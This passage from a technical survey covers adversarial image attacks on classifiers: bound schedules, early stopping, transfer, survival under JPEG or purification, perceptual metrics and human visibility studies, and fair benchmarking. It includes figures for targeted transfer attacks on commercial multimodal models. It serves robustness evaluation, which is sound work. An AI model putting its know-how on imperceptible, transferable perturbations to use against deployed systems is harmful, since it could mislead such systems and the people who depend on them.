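Wu and colleagues' method, HORNET, uses the second model's outputs to set the budget. It runs a fixed-budget attack on the first model, submits the result to the second, and adjusts ε by doubling and then binary search, much as AttackBench does. With PGD as the attack and up to 20 queries per image, it succeeded on 98.1% of images on average across the four defended models. Most of the improvement came within the first five to seven queries.

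This success rate is not directly comparable with those of the minimum-norm attacks because HORNET can query the target model, and its bound can rise to the full pixel range, where an attack can destroy the image. An earlier method that raised the bound in increments of 0.02 up to 0.3 averaged 75.2% with PGD.

The distances reported for HORNET also need checking. On one adversarially trained model, its median L∞ norm was 0.005, or little more than one pixel step, while the earlier method needed 0.24 with the same attack and the same pair of models. The increments of 0.02 are much too small to explain that gap. The printed algorithm also wrongly saves the last image that failed during the doubling phase instead of the first that succeeded.

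*AdvAD* compares perturbation sizes more cleanly because it varies only the number of stages in one attack. Fewer stages gave larger perturbations. All three versions fooled ResNet-50 on at least 99.7% of images, and the table shows how often the same images fooled three other undefended classifiers.

| Stages | Average L2 norm | MobileNet-V2 | Inception v3 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.06 | 18.3% | 22.6% | 15.1% |
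| 100 | 1.97 | 23.5% | 24.9% | 19.9% |
| 10 | 7.21 | 44.3% | 37.6% | 42.9% |

Transfer rose much more slowly than distortion. An L2 norm about seven times as large made the images roughly two to three times as likely to fool MobileNet-V2 and VGG-19, and less than twice as likely to fool Inception v3. Some of the successes in the first row may be images that the other models get wrong without any attack.

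More iterations can improve transfer even when the bound stays the same. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tested transfer attacks with a bound of 8/255 and steps of 0.8/255, so a pixel value could reach the bound in 10 iterations. For many attacks without momentum (a running average of past gradients), success kept rising within that bound and usually peaked at about 50 iterations. An attack misses these later gains if it stops at its first success on the source model, or if its bound reaches ε_max only in the last iteration.

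Running an attack for longer helps only up to a point, though. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) measured targeted attacks on six commercial models that process both images and text. The average success rate rose from 69.5% at 100 iterations to 85.5% at 300, then fell to 82.5% at 400 and recovered to 84.5% at 500.

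The best step schedule may also differ for transfer attacks. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) found that shrinking steps improved the transfer of MI-FGSM, an iterative sign attack with momentum, and made its success rate more stable as the number of iterations changed. This is compatible with the small advantage Li and colleagues found for growing steps, because they measured distortion on the attacked model. Their schedule may be the wrong choice for a transfer attack.

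### Compression, resizing and cleaning

Image processing can undo a perturbation that stops just past the boundary. For example, reducing an 8-bit image to 16 evenly spaced levels puts the levels 17 steps apart. If the original values are spread evenly, a change of one step alters the resulting level for about 1 value in 17, and a change of eight steps alters it for about 8 in 17. Each value that switches levels changes by 17 steps, so processing can also make a small perturbation larger at a few pixels.

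JPEG compression rounds the frequency components of small blocks of an image, more coarsely at lower quality settings. A small change disappears unless it pushes a component past a rounding threshold. Shrinking an image usually averages neighbouring pixels, so changes in opposite directions partly cancel.

*AdvAD* tested its main attack under JPEG compression and reduced bit depth and reports better results than competing attacks at most settings. The attacks differ in many ways, so this comparison can't isolate what an attack loses by stopping early. The paper's tests of purification, which tries to remove a perturbation before the model classifies the image, come closer because they include both the main attack and the version that pauses after each success.

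Against the purifier NRP, the main attack succeeded on 51.5% of images and the pausing version on 13.4%. Against a diffusion-based purifier, the rates were 31.2% and 10.2%. Against denoised smoothing, they were almost equal, at 29.5% and 27.6%. The pausing version also weakened its changes in less important parts of the image, but this had almost no effect on the L2 norm, so pausing probably accounts for most of the difference. Because its images were unrounded, the comparison doesn't show how much pausing would lower the success rate of an attack that tests 8-bit images, such as Li and colleagues'.

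A larger perturbation doesn't always survive a defense better. *AdvAD* also tested attacks on a model that classifies many noisy copies of each image and combines the answers. At the lowest noise level, this procedure got 17.3% of the original images wrong. AdvDrop, which removes image detail, raised the error rate to 25.2% with an average L2 norm of 5.97, while the main AdvAD attack raised it to 28.2% with a norm of 2.41.

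### Choosing a margin

With a confidence margin κ, the attack continues past the first success until m ≤ −κ, where m is the score difference that FMN uses, which is negative when the model errs. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a similar setting. For a targeted attack, the target class's score must exceed every other score by at least κ.

FMN's distance estimate can also be used to approximate how much extra perturbation a margin requires. In the example at the start of this section, a margin of 10 requires 10/4 = 2.5 steps beyond the boundary. The boundary is at 2.5 steps, so this margin doubles the perturbation.

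The same κ can require very different distances beyond the boundary on different models. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 10 leaves its answers unchanged, but a margin of 10 then requires only 0.25 steps beyond the boundary. A tester who compares models should therefore set the margin as an additional distance, such as two pixel steps after the first success, although this may add little confidence where the scores are nearly flat.

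If the image must survive processing such as compression or resizing, the attack can apply that processing to a copy at each candidate stopping point and stop only if the model still gets the copy wrong. Each copy requires one more run of the model. If the image must transfer to other models, the attack can continue until several models get it wrong. The tester should then measure transfer on a model that wasn't used in the stopping decision, because the attack has already selected images that fool the models that were.

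An attack may reach ε_max after fooling the model but before reaching the margin. Counting this as a failure would understate the attack success rate, so the log should record the first success and the margin separately. The attack can also save the first successful image and keep running, so that the tester has the smaller perturbation for the curve of accuracy against ε and the later one for transfer or processing tests. This takes more computation than stopping at the first success, but avoids a second run from the beginning.

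## Measuring whether the change can be seen

Stopping early makes the perturbation smaller, but a smaller norm doesn't always make the change harder for people to see. Papers on adversarial images usually report some of six measures. L∞, L2, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and structural similarity (SSIM) compare the pixels of an altered image with those of its original. LPIPS compares how a neural network responds to the two images, and FID compares two sets of images.

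### From norms to decibels

The L∞ norm doesn't depend on how many values changed and, like the L2 norm, it doesn't depend on where the changes are. Moving a perturbation from a patch of grass to a patch of clear sky leaves both norms unchanged.

The L2 norm also grows with the size of the image. Changing every value by one step gives an L2 norm of about 55 steps for a 32 × 32 colour image and 388 for a 224 × 224 one. PSNR removes this effect by averaging the squared changes over all n values, which gives the mean squared error, or MSE:

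$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}, \qquad \mathrm{MSE} = \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{n}$$

A higher PSNR means less distortion. For images of the same size, PSNR is the L2 norm of the perturbation on a logarithmic scale, so a good result on both is no stronger evidence than a good result on either.

If every value moves by ε steps, the MSE is ε² and the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\varepsilon}$$

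The minimum PSNR is about 48, 42, 36, 30 and 24 decibels (dB) for ε = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, because the MSE cannot exceed ε². Each doubling of ε lowers the minimum by about 6 dB. A reported PSNR of 27 dB at ε = 8 would therefore indicate a mistake in the clipping or in the reported bound.

A PSNR above the minimum means that some values moved by less than ε. For example, Li and colleagues report an average PSNR of 52.93 dB for their early-stopping attack on ResNet-50, with a largest change of one step. That PSNR corresponds to an MSE of 255²/10^5.293, or about 0.33. If no value changes by more than one step, each squared change is 0 or 1, so the MSE equals the share of values that changed. About a third of the values changed, which agrees with the estimate from the L2 norm.

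Interpreting PSNR this way requires knowing the largest change. Changing about 0.5% of the values by eight steps each gives the same PSNR as a faint change to a third of the image, but the few hundred scattered specks it produces may be easier to see.

If rounding removes a perturbation completely, the MSE is zero and the PSNR is infinite, which makes the average PSNR over the test set infinite too. A tester has to leave such images out of the average or cap their PSNR, and should report which.

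### Structural similarity

SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images. In an explanation of the common measures, the German organisation appliedAI gives a formula equivalent to

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2bb' + C_1}{b^2 + b'^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2s + C_2}{v + v' + C_2}$$

Here b and b′ are the mean pixel values of the original and the altered image, v and v′ are their variances, and s is their covariance, which is high when the two images get lighter and darker in the same places. The first fraction compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by numbers near zero. Identical images score 1. Software normally calculates SSIM in many small windows and averages the results, because calculating it once for the whole image can work poorly.

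Suppose an attack adds or subtracts ε at random in a window, without following the pattern already there. The mean hardly changes, the covariance stays at v, and the variance rises to v + ε². SSIM is then about

$$\frac{2v + C_2}{2v + \varepsilon^2 + C_2}$$

The table uses C₂ = 58.5, the common value for 8-bit images. The pixel values have a standard deviation of 2 steps in the smooth window, as in a clear sky, and 40 steps in the textured window.

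| ε | PSNR | SSIM, smooth window | SSIM, textured window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 dB | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 42.1 dB | 0.943 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 36.1 dB | 0.806 | 0.995 |
| 8 | 30.1 dB | 0.510 | 0.981 |
| 16 | 24.0 dB | 0.206 | 0.927 |

PSNR is the same for both windows, but SSIM falls much faster in the smooth one. This matches ordinary experience, since texture hides noise that would stand out against a plain background. Raising every value in a window by 8, which moves the mean from 120 to 128, also gives a PSNR of 30.1 dB, but SSIM stays at about 0.998 because the pattern is unchanged.

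Averaging SSIM over windows can hide the region where the attack is visible. If smooth sky covers a tenth of an image and scores 0.51 while the rest scores 0.98, the whole image scores 0.93. The lowest window score is more informative here. SSIM also depends on the window size, on whether the software gives more weight to the centre of each window, and on how it treats colour, so two papers' scores may not be comparable.

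A tester might want to gradually loosen a bound on SSIM instead of L∞. Clipping makes this easy for L∞, but *DASH* points out that no equivalent operation brings an image back to a chosen SSIM, LPIPS or FID. Its attack adds 1 − SSIM to the loss instead. Because of this, the attack's SSIM scores partly measure how well the optimisation worked, and its scores on other measures are better evidence of whether the change is visible.

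### Distances computed by neural networks

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) passes both images through a network trained to classify photographs and compares the activations, the network's internal responses, at several layers. At each position in a layer, it rescales the activations to unit length, multiplies each channel by a fitted weight and takes the squared distance between the two images. It then averages over positions and adds up the layers to give a score, where zero means no difference.

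The developers fitted the weights to predict which of two distorted versions people would choose as closer to the original. According to appliedAI, LPIPS agreed with people's choices more often than SSIM or the L2 distance did. But both distortions might be obvious, so these comparisons don't establish an LPIPS value below which people can't see a change.

LPIPS has a second weakness, which is specific to adversarial images. It is built from a classifier's activations, and attacks change the activations of classifiers. To test how much this matters, appliedAI attacked a VGG-16 classifier using PGD with ε = 0.05, or about 13 of 255 pixel levels. For comparison, it also added perturbations made for some images to other images. The attack fooled the classifier on 99% of the images and the swapped perturbations on only 7%, although the two kinds of perturbation looked much the same.

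When LPIPS also used VGG-16, it generally gave the real adversarial images larger distances than the swapped ones, with a gap of 0.181 between the two sets of scores. When LPIPS used AlexNet, the gap shrank to 0.005. So for PGD, choosing a network unlike the attacked model largely removed the problem. But attacks based on the Wasserstein distance shifted the scores with the other networks too. These tests used ten classes of photographs and one attacked classifier, so another pairing of attack and network could behave differently. A variant called E-LPIPS averages the distance over random transformations of both images, which its developers claim makes it harder to fool.

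FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, doesn't compare an altered image with its own original at all. It passes two sets of images through the classifier Inception v3, calculates the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features in each set, and compares them:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

FID can show that an attack gives a whole set of images an unusual look, but not that any one change is invisible. Shuffling the altered images so that none lines up with its original leaves FID unchanged, and a few badly damaged images in a large set may hardly affect it. FID also needs many images, since Inception v3 produces 2,048 features and a thousand images are too few to estimate how all those features relate to one another. *DASH* does not use FID as an optimisation target because FID is noisy on small batches.

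### When the measures disagree

Which attack looks best can depend on the measure. Li and colleagues compared their attack with three others on ResNet-50. PerC-AL keeps the perturbation small in a colour space designed to match human vision, and SSAH changes the image's high frequencies, where people notice changes less. The table gives averages, with L∞ converted to pixel steps.

| Attack | L∞ | L2 | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
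|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDrop | 15.8 | 3.17 | 41.9 dB | 0.987 | 0.0061 | 5.57 |
| PerC-AL | 33.4 | 2.05 | 46.4 dB | 0.989 | 0.0029 | 8.62 |
| SSAH | 8.4 | 2.65 | 43.7 dB | 0.991 | 0.0021 | 4.48 |
| Li and colleagues | 1 | 0.89 | 52.9 dB | 0.999 | 0.0003 | 1.12 |

Their own attack did best on every measure. Among the other three, PerC-AL had the lowest L2 norm and the best PSNR but the highest (worst) L∞ norm and FID, while SSAH did best on the remaining measures. PerC-AL's rank among the three therefore depends on which measure is reported.

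The choice of measure matters less here because one attack does better on all six. But the measures only rank the attacks and don't show when a change becomes visible. To address that, Li and colleagues present enlarged images and amplified perturbations, in which they report almost no noise pattern for their own attack. This evidence comes from the researchers' own inspection of selected examples, not from a test with viewers who don't know which image is which.

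### Why equal bounds can look different

The budget ε does not account for several properties of human vision, including how it responds to texture and colour. On a standard display, green produces about ten times as much brightness as blue at the same setting, so a change of 8 steps in the green channel alters brightness far more than the same change in the blue channel. Changing red, green and blue in the same direction also alters brightness more than changing them in opposite directions.

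Spatial frequency, the fineness of a pattern, also affects how visible a perturbation is. The eye is most sensitive to patterns with a few light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle and can't resolve more than roughly 60. On a screen with 96 pixels per inch, viewed from 60 cm, one degree covers about 40 pixels. A perturbation that alternates from pixel to pixel then has 20 cycles per degree, which is hard to see at low contrast. At the same ε, a perturbation that alternates in blocks of eight pixels has 2.5 cycles per degree and is much easier to see.

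Viewing distance and display change these numbers. At 120 cm, the pixel-by-pixel pattern has 40 cycles per degree and may disappear. Enlarging the image four times at 60 cm lowers this to 5 cycles per degree, close to where the eye is most sensitive. A person who zooms in may therefore see a perturbation that someone viewing the image normally would miss. Screen brightness, contrast settings and room lighting also affect visibility, so a claim that a perturbation is invisible needs to include the viewing conditions.

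### What viewers noticed

In *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) found that people can classify two altered versions of the same thumbnail differently even when both are the same L0, L2 or L∞ distance from the original. The study tested whether people could still recognise the content. People usually notice noise well before it stops them from recognising a panda, so the result doesn't support any threshold for visibility.

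*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) later measured visibility more directly, with 68 people recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. Participants used their own desktops, laptops or tablets, but not phones. They saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 × 299 pixels, and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation step by step. They submitted the image when it first looked different from the original, and could step back to the original at any time.

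Each person completed 34 trials in about 33 minutes. In four of them, the image suddenly became very noisy at the 20th step, and Sen and colleagues excluded anyone who responded more than two steps early or late. This left 42 participants.

The experiment applied ten perturbations to each photograph. Eight moved selected values towards mid-grey by equal amounts, and two came from attacks on Inception v3, one using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and one using PGD. For five of these perturbations, the table shows the median L∞ change at which participants noticed the perturbation on the panda, along with other norms calculated from that median. The 3-norm is the cube root of the sum of the cubed absolute changes. The FGSM row is an estimate that assumes almost every value changed by the same amount.

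| Change to the panda | Values changed | L∞ | L2 | 3-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red only, 288 scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 | 976 | 380 |
| All colours, 96 scattered pixels | 288 | 31 | 526 | 205 |
| Square in the centre | 30,603 | 6 | 1,050 | 188 |
| Whole image | 268,203 | 9.5 | 4,920 | 613 |
| FGSM | almost all | 4 | 2,060 | 257 |

The thresholds vary by a factor of about 14 under L∞ and 9 under L2, so people did not notice changes at a fixed value of either norm. The perturbations in the first two rows change the same number of values, but participants noticed the change sooner when it affected all three colours of a pixel. They also noticed a change to the central square sooner than a change to the whole image, perhaps because the square had a visible edge.

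In the cat image, how easily participants noticed a change depended on its location. They needed a median change of 62 steps to notice 288 altered red values scattered across the image, but only 37 when the same number of values were around the eyes. No norm of the perturbation can explain this difference, because changing the same number of values by the same amount gives the same norm wherever the values are.

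The 3-norm varies least in the table, by a factor of about 3. Sen and colleagues found that it fitted their data better than any other measure they tried, but still not well. They also rejected SSIM and the distance between features in the last hidden layer of Inception v3. On the macaw, this distance was 13.6 when participants first noticed the PGD perturbation but 1.8 when they noticed scattered red dots. Inception v3 was also the model under attack, so this is the same distortion that appliedAI found when LPIPS shared a network with the target.

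The results for the two attacks come closest to a detection threshold for adversarial noise. The median participant noticed FGSM on the panda at about 4 steps per value, or a PSNR of 36 dB. PGD on the macaw became noticeable at an L2 norm of 1,049, a root-mean-square change of about 2 steps, or 42 dB. Moving the whole macaw photograph towards mid-grey became noticeable only at 8.5 steps, or 29.5 dB, so no single PSNR threshold would be right for both changes to the macaw.

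Under these conditions, FGSM at 8/255 would have been visible on the panda to most participants. The one-step changes that Li and colleagues report have a root-mean-square size of about 0.6, well below both thresholds. This suggests their images would be hard to tell from the originals, although they used different photographs and attacks.

The thresholds shouldn't serve as general limits. They come from three photographs, viewed on screens and at distances that the researchers didn't control. Participants also knew that a change was coming and decided for themselves when it had become noticeable. People might miss much larger changes if they never see the original, or detect smaller ones if they switch rapidly between two aligned images.

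The results differ again when people are asked which image they prefer. In the user study in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), participants chose between original and altered images, so a score of 0.5 means no preference. The basic iterative method scored 0.497 at its usual small bound and 0.332 when its average L∞ norm rose to about 88 steps. At large norms, the score for an attack that changes texture fell only from 0.433 to 0.406, and the score for one that changes colour from 0.476 to 0.437, and neither of these two drops was statistically significant.

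This is good evidence that people tolerate changes to colour and texture better than pixel noise of similar L∞ size, but weak evidence about whether they notice the changes, since a viewer can see that a car has changed colour and still like the picture. Even with noise of up to 88 steps, participants chose the altered image a third of the time.

### Measurements from 2026

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) report visibility measurements more fully than most in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. They used PGD with a fixed bound of 8/255 to attack four models that answer questions about images, aiming to change how confident a model appeared without changing its answer. They saved the results as 8-bit images before measuring them, so their figures apply to what a viewer would see.

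Of the 120,000 saved images, 6.1% were identical to the originals. Among the rest, the L∞ norm of the change averaged between 7.6 and 7.9 steps for every combination of model and dataset. The attack therefore used nearly the whole bound, unlike an attack with early stopping. The table compares the attack's changes with those made by two ordinary image operations.

| Change | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
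|---|---|---|
| Saving again as a high-quality JPEG | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The attack's LPIPS was about eleven times that of the JPEG and slightly below that of the crop. Its SSIM was also between the two. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe the perturbation as small but do not claim it is invisible, and they say close inspection reveals it in a minority of images.

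That caution is right, because the crop is a poor reference for visible noise. Cropping and resizing move edges slightly, and SSIM compares pixels at the same positions, so the score drops sharply even though few people would notice the shift. Added noise can score better even when it is easy to see in a clear sky. The JPEG is a fairer comparison because it also changes pixel values without moving the content, and the attack's change was clearly larger than the JPEG's.

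The averages also don't show the images most likely to attract attention. The highest LPIPS for any image was 0.385, almost six times the mean, and the lowest SSIM was 0.666. Spotting one such image among a thousand is enough to make a viewer suspicious.

In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) also measured how visibility changes with the bound, using attacks on models that steer cars. As they raised ε, SSIM fell and LPIPS rose, while the attack succeeded more often. They found that raising ε beyond their chosen setting damaged the images noticeably but made the attack only slightly more successful.

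The attack, however, turns the image into a compact code, changes the code and part of the process that generates an image from it, and then converts the result back into pixels. Their ε bound of 0.03 applies to those internal changes, not directly to the pixels. On the 0-to-1 pixel scale, 0.03 would be just under 8 of the 255 steps, but a change of that size in the code could alter the pixels by more or less. The curves therefore show a trade-off for this attack, but a tester can't use them to predict the SSIM at a pixel bound of 8/255.

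Zeng and colleagues base their claim of imperceptibility on SSIM, LPIPS, FID and example images. On daytime scenes for the driving model SimLingo, their attack had the lowest LPIPS, 0.074, but PerC-AL had a higher SSIM, 0.973 compared with 0.961. They nevertheless describe their attack as better than all its competitors in perceptual quality on these scenes. For ordinary PGD on the same scenes, they report an LPIPS of 0.346, about five times the average that Khanmohammadi and colleagues found with PGD at 8/255. Readers can infer little about an attack's visibility from its name unless they also know the bound, the images and the LPIPS network.

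An attack with a growing pixel bound can produce curves of SSIM and LPIPS against ε with little extra work. The tester saves a copy of the image just before each increase in the bound and measures all the copies afterwards. The curves for every image then include the stages at which the attack had not yet succeeded.

### A procedure for testers

1. **Measure the saved file.** Save the altered image in the format that people and the model will receive, load it again, and subtract the original. Check that the loaded image still fools the model. Measurements of the unrounded image can include changes that no viewer will ever see, or miss damage that compression adds.

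2. **Report more than one kind of measure.** The L∞ norm and PSNR together show how large and how widespread the change is. SSIM adds information about smooth areas, and LPIPS compares the images in a different way. State the SSIM window and the network used for LPIPS, which should differ from the attacked model. Leave FID for large sets of images.

3. **Show the distribution.** Give the median, the 95th percentile and the worst value for each measure, and print the worst images at full size. Count images that rounding left unchanged separately. Failed attacks also need their own figures, because dropping them can make an attack look gentler by removing the images that needed the largest changes.

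4. **Add harmless changes for comparison.** Re-saving as a JPEG and a slight crop are useful. Random noise with the same L∞ norm and PSNR as the perturbation is better still, because it shows whether the pattern of the attack, and not just its size, affects the scores.

5. **Ask people before claiming that a change is imperceptible.** Show each viewer the original and the altered image in random order and ask which one has been altered. Fix the display size and viewing distance, decide whether viewers may zoom or switch between the images, and include some obvious changes to check attention. Use smooth images as well as textured ones.

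The number of trials limits how strongly a study can claim that viewers don't see the change. If viewers see the change in a share d of the pairs and guess in the rest, they will be right in ½ + d/2 of all pairs. Suppose they are right in half of 100 independent trials. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%, so they might still be seeing the change in up to about 20% of pairs. With 1,000 trials, the same result would lower that limit to about 6%. Repeated answers from the same viewer, or about the same image, aren't fully independent, so a real study needs more trials.

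## Comparing growing, fixed and shrinking bounds

How much an attack can gain from a growing bound depends on how quickly its success rises with the bound. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* for a targeted attack on three commercial models that process both images and text, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They ran the attack on 100 image pairs at four fixed L∞ bounds. The table gives the average over the three models.

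| Bound | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% |

Yuan and colleagues describe 32/255 as far above the range usually considered imperceptible. Between 8/255 and 16/255, success rose by about 4 percentage points per pixel step. An attack that grows its bound to 32/255 would therefore look about 20 points stronger than one with a fixed bound of 16/255, even if the growth itself contributed nothing.

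The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much growing the bound could reduce its average size. If every pair that succeeded at one bound would also succeed at the larger ones, 4.0% of pairs first succeed at 4/255, another 24.3% at 8/255 and another 31.7% at 16/255. An attack that tried these three bounds in turn and stopped at its first success would use an average bound of about 12/255 on the successful pairs, compared with 16/255 for the fixed attack. The reduction is modest because more than half of the successes need a bound above 8/255. The attacker would also have to query the commercial model after each stage to know when to stop.

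For some attacks, the bound hardly affects success. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (2022) reports 100% success at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. The perturbations had L∞ norms of about 4.4, 7.2 and 8.5 pixel steps, so at the largest bound the attack used only about half of what it was allowed. The first norm exceeds its bound of 4, which suggests a small error in the clipping or the measurement. Two attacks that succeed on every image at ε_max can be compared only by their distortion.

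### A fair test

A tester can measure the effect of growing the bound by running the same attack with a bound fixed at ε_max and with one that grows to ε_max. Both versions should use the same loss, starting images and maximum number of gradient evaluations, and each should be run with and without early stopping. Comparing the runs with early stopping shows whether growing the bound reduces distortion more than early stopping alone does, while comparing the runs without it shows whether growing the bound changes the number of images on which the attack succeeds within ε_max.

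This takes only two runs per image, because early stopping doesn't change anything before the first success. The tester can let each run finish and save both the first successful image and the successful image with the highest loss.

The growing bound must rise slowly enough to restrict the steps, or the attack will produce the same images as it would with a fixed bound. But using the same step size for both versions can put the growing one at a disadvantage. With a step of 2 and a bound of 1, a pixel value that has reached +1 jumps to −1 when its gradient sign changes, skipping the values in between. It is fairer to tune the step size of each version separately, with the same number of trials and on images that the final test doesn't use.

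To start both versions from the same points, the tester can use the original image and a few random points within the smallest bound. The tester should also run the fixed version with PGD's usual random start within ε_max, so that the shared starting points don't weaken it.

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) argues that a fair comparison needs the most efficient implementation of the baseline attack. It speeds up PGD by detecting loops. Because PGD's step size is constant, it will repeat the same loop forever if it returns to an image it has already visited, so it can stop there without weakening the attack. An attack with a growing bound can't stop there, because the next increase may break the loop, but it can skip the remaining iterations at the current bound.

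Attacks that run for the same number of iterations can use different amounts of computation. Cinà and colleagues point out that some attacks need one forward and one backward pass per iteration, while others add restarts or internal searches. AttackBench therefore wraps the target model in code that counts every pass, halts the attack at the limit and keeps the best adversarial image found. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which uses AttackBench to judge robustness tests, also counts both forward and backward passes. If a growing attack tests a rounded copy of each image, its count should include those extra forward passes.

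The number of random starts can greatly change an attack's score. The software library ART gives APGD five random starts, while the original implementation gives it one. Under AttackBench's limit, the extra starts used up the passes before the search could reach smaller bounds, and APGD's score under the L1 norm on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9% to about 26%.

If the aim is small distortion, a single run at ε_max is too weak a baseline because it does not minimize the perturbation, so the test should include a fixed-budget attack that searches for the smallest successful ε within the same total number of passes. In AttackBench, APGD with such a search matched DDN's score under L2 on CIFAR-10. It used fewer passes on average (about 1,530, compared with 1,996 for DDN) but took longer (about 709 seconds, compared with 278), so testers should also report running time.

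No published experiment appears to have compared a growing clip bound with a fixed one under these conditions. The closest experiments, by Li and colleagues and in *AdvAD*, vary the step sizes instead.

### Plotting distortion without losing the failures

The most useful plot shows the share of all attacked images that have a successful perturbation of at most a given size, using measured sizes instead of ε_max. A fixed-bound attack that runs to the end often produces a curve that stays near zero and then jumps just below ε_max. The jump occurs because the attack leaves its perturbations near the bound, and it doesn't mean that the model withstands smaller ones.

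Average distortion can be misleading if it includes only the successful attacks. The following table uses invented data to give the L∞ distortion, in pixel steps, of two attacks on the same five images with ε_max = 16.

| Image | Stronger attack | Weaker attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 9 | failed |
| 5 | 14 | failed |
| Average over successes | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Average with failures counted as 16 | 6.6 | 9.0 |

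The stronger attack finds a smaller perturbation on every image, but its average over successes is higher because it also succeeds on the two difficult images. On the three images where both attacks succeed, the stronger attack averages 3.3 and the weaker one 4.3. The median is a safer measure if the tester counts each failure as a perturbation larger than any successful one. It is 5 for the stronger attack and 6 for the weaker one.

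Counting failures as ε_max has a useful interpretation. Let d_i be the distortion on image i, with d_i infinite if the attack fails, and let N be the number of images. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(d_i,\varepsilon_{max}) = \int_0^{\varepsilon_{max}}\big(1-\mathrm{ASR}(\varepsilon)\big)\,d\varepsilon$$

where ASR(ε) is the share of images with d_i ≤ ε. The average is therefore the area under the curve of accuracy against ε, and a lower area means a stronger attack.

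AttackBench builds its score from this area. If ρ is the model's accuracy on the original images, A is the area for the attack and A* is the area for the reference curve, the score is

$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

where ε₀ is the bound at which the reference curve reaches zero. In the invented example, the stronger attack supplies the whole reference curve, so ε₀ = 14 and A* = 6.6. Counting each failure as 14 gives the weaker attack an area of 8.2 and a score of 5.8/7.4, or about 78%. The stronger attack scores 100%.

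### Starting with a loose bound

Some attacks, like the point-cloud attack mentioned earlier, shrink the bound instead of growing it. To try to avoid poor local solutions, they first allow larger perturbations than the final bound permits, then tighten the limit.

The step size can also shrink during an attack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced APGD, which starts with large steps to explore the allowed region. APGD later halves the step size, for example when fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check have raised the loss.

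*Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution* compared three step sizes under a fixed bound of 8/255. The target was a network that enlarges images, so a lower PSNR for the enlarged image means a more successful attack. At eightfold enlargement, constant steps of ε/T gave 22.9 dB, constant steps of ε gave 25.2 dB, and shrinking steps of ε/t gave 17.1 dB. The PSNR of the altered input was similar in all three cases (37.7 to 38.9 dB). Large early steps helped here, but the shrinking steps also add up to more than ε, while the steps of ε/T add up to exactly ε, so the comparison changes the total length of the steps as well as their pattern.

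### The Constraint Relaxation attack

The Constraint Relaxation attack, which Pan, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* in 2025, repeatedly loosens and tightens an L∞ bound. Its 150 iterations form five cycles of 30. The step size α starts at half of ε and halves with each new cycle. For the first 10 iterations of a cycle, the bound is ε + α. It then returns to ε for 10 iterations, drops to ε − α for a single iteration, and returns to ε for the last 9. With ε = 8/255, the values in pixel steps are:

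| Iterations | Step size | First 10 | Next 10 | One iteration | Last 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 31–60 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 61–90 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 91–120 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 8 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 121–150 | 0.25 | 8.25 | 8 | 7.75 | 8 |

After every iteration, the attack clips the image to the current bound. It then clips a copy to within 8 steps of the original and tests whether the copy fools the model. If it does, the attack returns the copy and stops. Otherwise, it continues from the first image, which may differ from the original by more than 8 steps. Every returned image is therefore within the fixed bound, although the attack may have made larger changes earlier.

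The single iteration at the lower bound partially restarts the attack. In the first cycle, it reduces every change larger than 4 to 4. The next step can return such a change to 8 or reduce it to 0, depending on the gradient sign, so the attack can revise each pixel without starting over.

The attack also tries several wrong classes, choosing those the model rates most likely after a preliminary PGD run. It has five restarts, but later ones include only images whose margin was below 0.05 after the previous attempt.

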